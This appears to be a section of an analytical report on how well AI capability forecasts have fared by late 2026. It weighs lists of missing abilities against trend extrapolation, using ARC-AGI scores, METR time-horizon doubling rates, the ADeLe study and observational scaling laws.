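None of the 15 models in the ADeLe study is newer than early 2025. The questions are all text, and about a third come from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. The study is therefore much better evidence about exam questions than about agents that work for hours with tools.

Some scales were also too easy for the strongest models, which still got more than half of the level 5 questions right. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that success falls to zero at level 20, and gave this assumption half the total weight in the calculation. An ability score of 7 therefore depends heavily on this assumption. The researchers propose extending the scales to level 10.

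Using a language model to rate the questions is less of a problem. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people, and using DeepSeek-V3 instead hardly changed the predictions. Using a much smaller Llama model lowered the average AUROC on familiar tasks from 0.84 to 0.80. Better raters can't remove every error, because two wordings of a question will usually get the same ratings even if the model being tested answers one correctly and the other wrongly.

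The main limitation for forecasting future models is that a profile describes one finished model. After each release, someone has to test the new model and train a new predictor. Comparing the profiles of successive models doesn't necessarily show what will come next. In the Llama family, abilities rose with size, but going from 90 billion to 405 billion parameters added little on nearly every scale. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected slow progress. Reasoning models then did clearly better at logic, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, and some had only 7 billion parameters. Their profiles showed where the new training had helped, but only after developers had built the models.

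## How forecasts from lists have fared against forecasts from trends

Researchers can now check enough dated predictions against actual models to compare forecasts based on what AI lacks with forecasts that extend the trend in past measurements.

The cases below include successes and failures of both kinds of forecast. In each, someone published a prediction, or a trend that implies one, before anyone knew the outcome, and there is now evidence about whether it was right. Famous predictions are the easiest to find, so the cases are not a random sample and a count of hits and misses would mean little. It is more useful to ask whether each forecaster was right about which weakness would last, when it would end and how much it would matter.

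### The gaps named in October 2025

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close every gap in this table except continual learning, which they thought needed a breakthrough.

| Gap | Test | Score in 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | SPACE | GPT-5 70.8%, people 88.9% | Unscored |
| Spatial memory | MindCube | GPT-5 59.7%, below the human average | Unscored |
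| Intuitive physics | IntPhys 2 | Best models slightly above chance | Unscored |
| Hallucination | SimpleQA | GPT-5 hallucinated on over 30% of questions | Unscored |
| Abstract induction | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% for the winning competition entry | 91.25% for the winning entry |
| Continual learning | Memory storage tests | GPT-5 0 out of 10 points | Unscored, but agents learn within a task by keeping notes |

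The unscored rows have a baseline but no later result on the same test, so they count neither for nor against the forecast. High scores on ARC-AGI can't replace the missing results, because its puzzles don't depend on how real objects fall or look from another side.

The forecast for abstract induction did well. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a year after the best entry had scored 24.03%. It is less clear that Khoja and Hiscott gave the right reason. They thought the models' main problem was seeing the puzzles, so better perception would fix it. Frieder describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In it, several agents write programs that transform the grids, test them and pass the results to another agent for revision. This looks more like an improvement in searching for rules than in perception, although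 the underlying model may have improved at both.

### Continual learning at the end of 2026

Agents can now learn a lot during a single long task. In Frieder's entry for ARC-AGI-3, an agent tries a few moves at a time to test its guesses about a game's rules, and it keeps notes on the results that remain available after its context window fills up. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's best paper prize with a related method, which records everything the model saw and did and lets the model search that record with code.

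Neither method changes the model's parameters in response to what happens in a game. One of Frieder's submissions swaps in new parameters after six hours, but those came from training done before the test games. Khoja and Hiscott had suggested that a real solution might be "durable weight updates", meaning lasting changes to the parameters. They quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thought a model might even update its parameters while working through a long context.

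The Continual-ARC and EBR-bench results also show little evidence that models retain what they learn from one task to the next, although clear instructions about what to save helped on Continual-ARC.

Khoja and Hiscott were therefore right about which weakness would persist, at least for the first 14 months. They expect one standard breakthrough to fix it, but that is still untested.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

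François Chollet, then at Google, released the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 because he thought existing tests rewarded memorised skills rather than the ability to learn new ones. He and his colleagues have since replaced it twice.

| Benchmark | Launch | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3 0% (2020), GPT-4o 5% (2024) | OpenAI's o3 76%, or 88% with far more computation (December 2024) |
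| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models under 1% | GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, or 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (November 2026) |

A forecaster with only a trend line would have done very badly on the first version of ARC-AGI. Scores for OpenAI's general-purpose models had risen by five points in four years. At that pace they would have reached 75% around 2080, but o3 reached that score within months. Extrapolation was no easier at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, when almost every score was close to zero. Ho and colleagues explain that when no model does well on a new benchmark, the data lie on the flat part of the S-shaped curve, so their method probably overestimates how hard the benchmark is.

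Chollet's record is also mixed. In 2024 he argued that making language models larger would not solve ARC-AGI, because they mostly retrieved patterns from training and couldn't adapt to a new task while working on it. He expected a solution to combine neural networks with a search over programs. When o3 succeeded, he called the result a genuine advance and suggested that the model was searching over possible lines of reasoning, which he regarded as a kind of program search. He also predicted that o3 would score under 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2, and it scored 3%.

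Chollet correctly identified a weakness in the models of 2024 and predicted that it would persist in o3, which it did. But neither claim included a date for when models would overcome it, and they did so much sooner than the slow progress before 2024 suggested. It took about five years for a model to pass 75% on the first version of ARC-AGI, less than two years on the second, and about six months on the third if we count the adapted setup.

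If the missing ingredient is an ability, these systems seem to have gained it. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, so it wasn't simply trying everything. If the ingredient is a mechanism, nothing obvious in these systems corresponds to it, since Frieder found no single decisive component.

Systems that work in very different ways can also solve some of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public puzzles (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Faisal mentions a neural network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69%. A forecaster waiting for one particular invention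 would have had trouble saying which of these systems contained it.

ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its benchmark for early 2027, which is meant to test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize describes the series as a way to measure whatever gap remains, so the ability being tested can change each time AI acquires the last one. These changes would be a fair objection to a claim that any one version measures AGI. The benchmarks are good at finding current weaknesses but don't help much in predicting how long each will last.

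### Claims that current methods would fail

In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, because he thought no text explained this. Language models were answering the question correctly by 2023, so the prediction was wrong. That doesn't refute his wider view that text contains too little information about the physical world. The poor scores on IntPhys 2 in 2025 fit that view better.

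His other well-known argument was mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time, and LeCun supposed that each has some chance ε of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. If the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

P(correct) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each token had a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, a 5,000-token answer would be right less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded in 2023 that this couldn't be fixed without a major redesign. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that a model can't recover from an error has turned out to be too strong. Reasoning models routinely notice mistakes and go back over them while writing thousands of tokens. Agents still become less reliable on longer tasks, so LeCun had found a real weakness, but it didn't put a fixed limit on what these models could do.

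LeCun has since narrowed his claim, and in October 2026 he made an exception for programming and mathematics. A forecaster who took his earlier arguments to cover all long chains of reasoning would have failed to predict most of what happened.

Gary Marcus predicted in 2020 that systems without detailed internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2". If he meant systems that engineers had not deliberately equipped with such models, he was wrong, since ordinary training produced systems far better at following a story. If he meant systems that contain no internal model of any kind, he may be right, but nobody could have used his prediction to identify in advance which systems would fail. Marcus has also argued that he was right to call for hybrids, because newer models write and run computer code, which is explicit and symbolic. Frieder's agents are a good example. But Marcus had also wanted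 a large store of abstract knowledge and a running record of each situation, and training supplied much of that without a separate design for either.

In 2022 Marcus offered a bet on five things he said AI would not be able to do in 2029, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. The bet is still open, but his prediction about coding looks vulnerable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that agents have already written a C compiler, which would take a person many weeks or months. The compiler was imperfect, so it wouldn't meet Marcus's standard of reliably bug-free code.

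Demis Hassabis drew a distinction that has held up better when he said in January 2025 that AI needed to invent its own hypotheses about science, "not just prove existing ones" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*). Faisal reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has since produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The result is extraordinary, but the hypothesis dates from 1859, so it isn't an example of AI inventing one. Hassabis also listed reasoning as missing, and that gap closed much faster than the gap in invention seems to be closing.

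### How the time-horizon forecasts did

Trend forecasters have a great advantage in that their predictions are numerical. In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (restated in METR 2026). The longest was then about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon at 27 hours.

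The next table compares several forecasts with the outcome. The first two rows and the fourth extend published trends to November 2026.

| Basis of the forecast | Published | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month doubling time | March 2025 | 7 hours | Up to 27 hours |
| The faster four-month doubling time METR thought possible | March 2025 | 32 hours | Up to 27 hours |
| A very fast 2025, which Ryan Greenblatt had considered plausible | Early 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
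| Ho and colleagues' capability trend | Late 2025 | Just under 40 hours | Up to 27 hours |
| Cotra's first forecast | January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |
| Cotra's revised guess | March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |

The seven-month trend was too slow by a factor of almost four. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.8 doublings, which at seven months each would have taken until around the end of 2027. A forecast that is a year late is a serious problem for a company or government planning over two years, but it is still more precise than anything a list without dates can offer.

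Two forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, show how hard it is to know when to abandon a trend. In January 2026, the older trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for recent acceleration, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was released with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in March she judged that her forecast had been much too low. The first forecast now looks very good and the revision looks too high, but this comparison is tentative because the 27-hour figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, and because Cotra had doubted that METR would be able to measure horizons of 100 hours at all. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that puts the latest models at about a working week, which is at the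 top of her January range.

People who expected a sudden acceleration have also been wrong about when it would come. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about a quarter of that. The same month, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that models were behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. In the scenario, the best score on a software benchmark reached 85% by the end of August, while the actual best score was about 75%.

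By November 2026 the comparison had reversed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of this speed-up to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz puts the speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. *AI 2027* had included the effect of AI on AI research, which a straight-line trend leaves out, but it predicted the rise in benchmark scores too early and the speed-up too late.

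The opposite prediction, a slowdown, has not come true yet either. *METR Time Horizons* calculated early in 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold a year, so the fast pace has lasted through most of 2026.

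### How solid the trend is

The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62.

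*WeirdML Time Horizons* also finds rapid growth on a second benchmark, with time horizons doubling every 4.8 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. But it estimates Opus 4.6's horizon at 38 hours, while METR estimated about 12. Forecasters can probably trust the general pace, but should be careful with absolute horizons such as "a day of work".

Part of the earlier acceleration may have come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model could therefore extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models' horizons rose through most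 of this lower range in 2023 and 2024, which may have made progress look faster than it was. This can't explain the pace of progress in 2026, because difficulty rises almost steadily beyond 30 minutes.

### From benchmark trends to ordinary work

A trend forecaster can predict a benchmark score correctly but misjudge how much the benchmark matters. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three focus heavily on programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to training by trial and error because developers can check answers automatically.

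METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate how far benchmark scores overstate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in real use. The task lengths expected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply.

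This is a strong reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of automation, but the exact ratios are somewhat doubtful. Naam converts general index scores into time horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements. He also discusses the objections that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be well ahead. Even if he is wrong by a factor of five, a large gap would remain.

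Hassabis's list would have helped forecasters anticipate this, since he had complained in January 2025 that AI systems were inconsistent and couldn't invent hypotheses. The list of ten abilities from Hendrycks and colleagues has no heading for judgement or reliability. Forecasters couldn't have used either list to estimate whether the shortfall would be a factor of two or of forty.

### Predicting larger models from a few dimensions

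The two approaches needn't be rivals. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto combined them in what they called observational scaling laws. Ordinary scaling laws require someone to train a series of models of increasing size, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues used about 100 models that other people had already released. The method works as follows:

1. Principal component analysis reduces the models' scores on standard benchmarks to a few capability dimensions. Three captured nearly all the variation, and most of it lay along the first.
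2. Within each family of models, each dimension rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into capability.
3. For a harder task, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the weaker models and use it to predict the stronger ones:

expected score = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c)

Each S is a model's position on one dimension, each w is how much the task depends on that dimension, and c sets the task's overall difficulty. Suppose a task depends only on the first dimension, with a weight of 1, and that models at 0 and 1 score 5% and 13%. The curve then gives a score of 74% for a model at 4. Someone who saw only the two weaker models' raw scores might have thought that models were far from doing the task well.

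Ruan and colleagues found that they could predict several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in larger models, as well as GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests. This shows that a small number of dimensions can be useful for forecasting, but these dimensions were factors extracted from test scores rather than ingredients that anyone had listed beforehand. The method also depends on future models resembling past ones. The line fitted to each model family relates capability to training computation, so it can't be used to predict the arrival of a new technique, such as the reasoning models that OpenAI released later that year.

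It is still uncertain whether several dimensions forecast better than one. Ho and colleagues' single number predicted time horizons well, and the four-axis index beat a one-axis version, but neither test was limited to models released after the data used for fitting. A proper test would fit both versions to models released before a fixed date and compare their predictions for later models. It would also include some tasks that developers had not yet trained for, because almost any number that rises with time predicts performance on familiar tasks fairly well.
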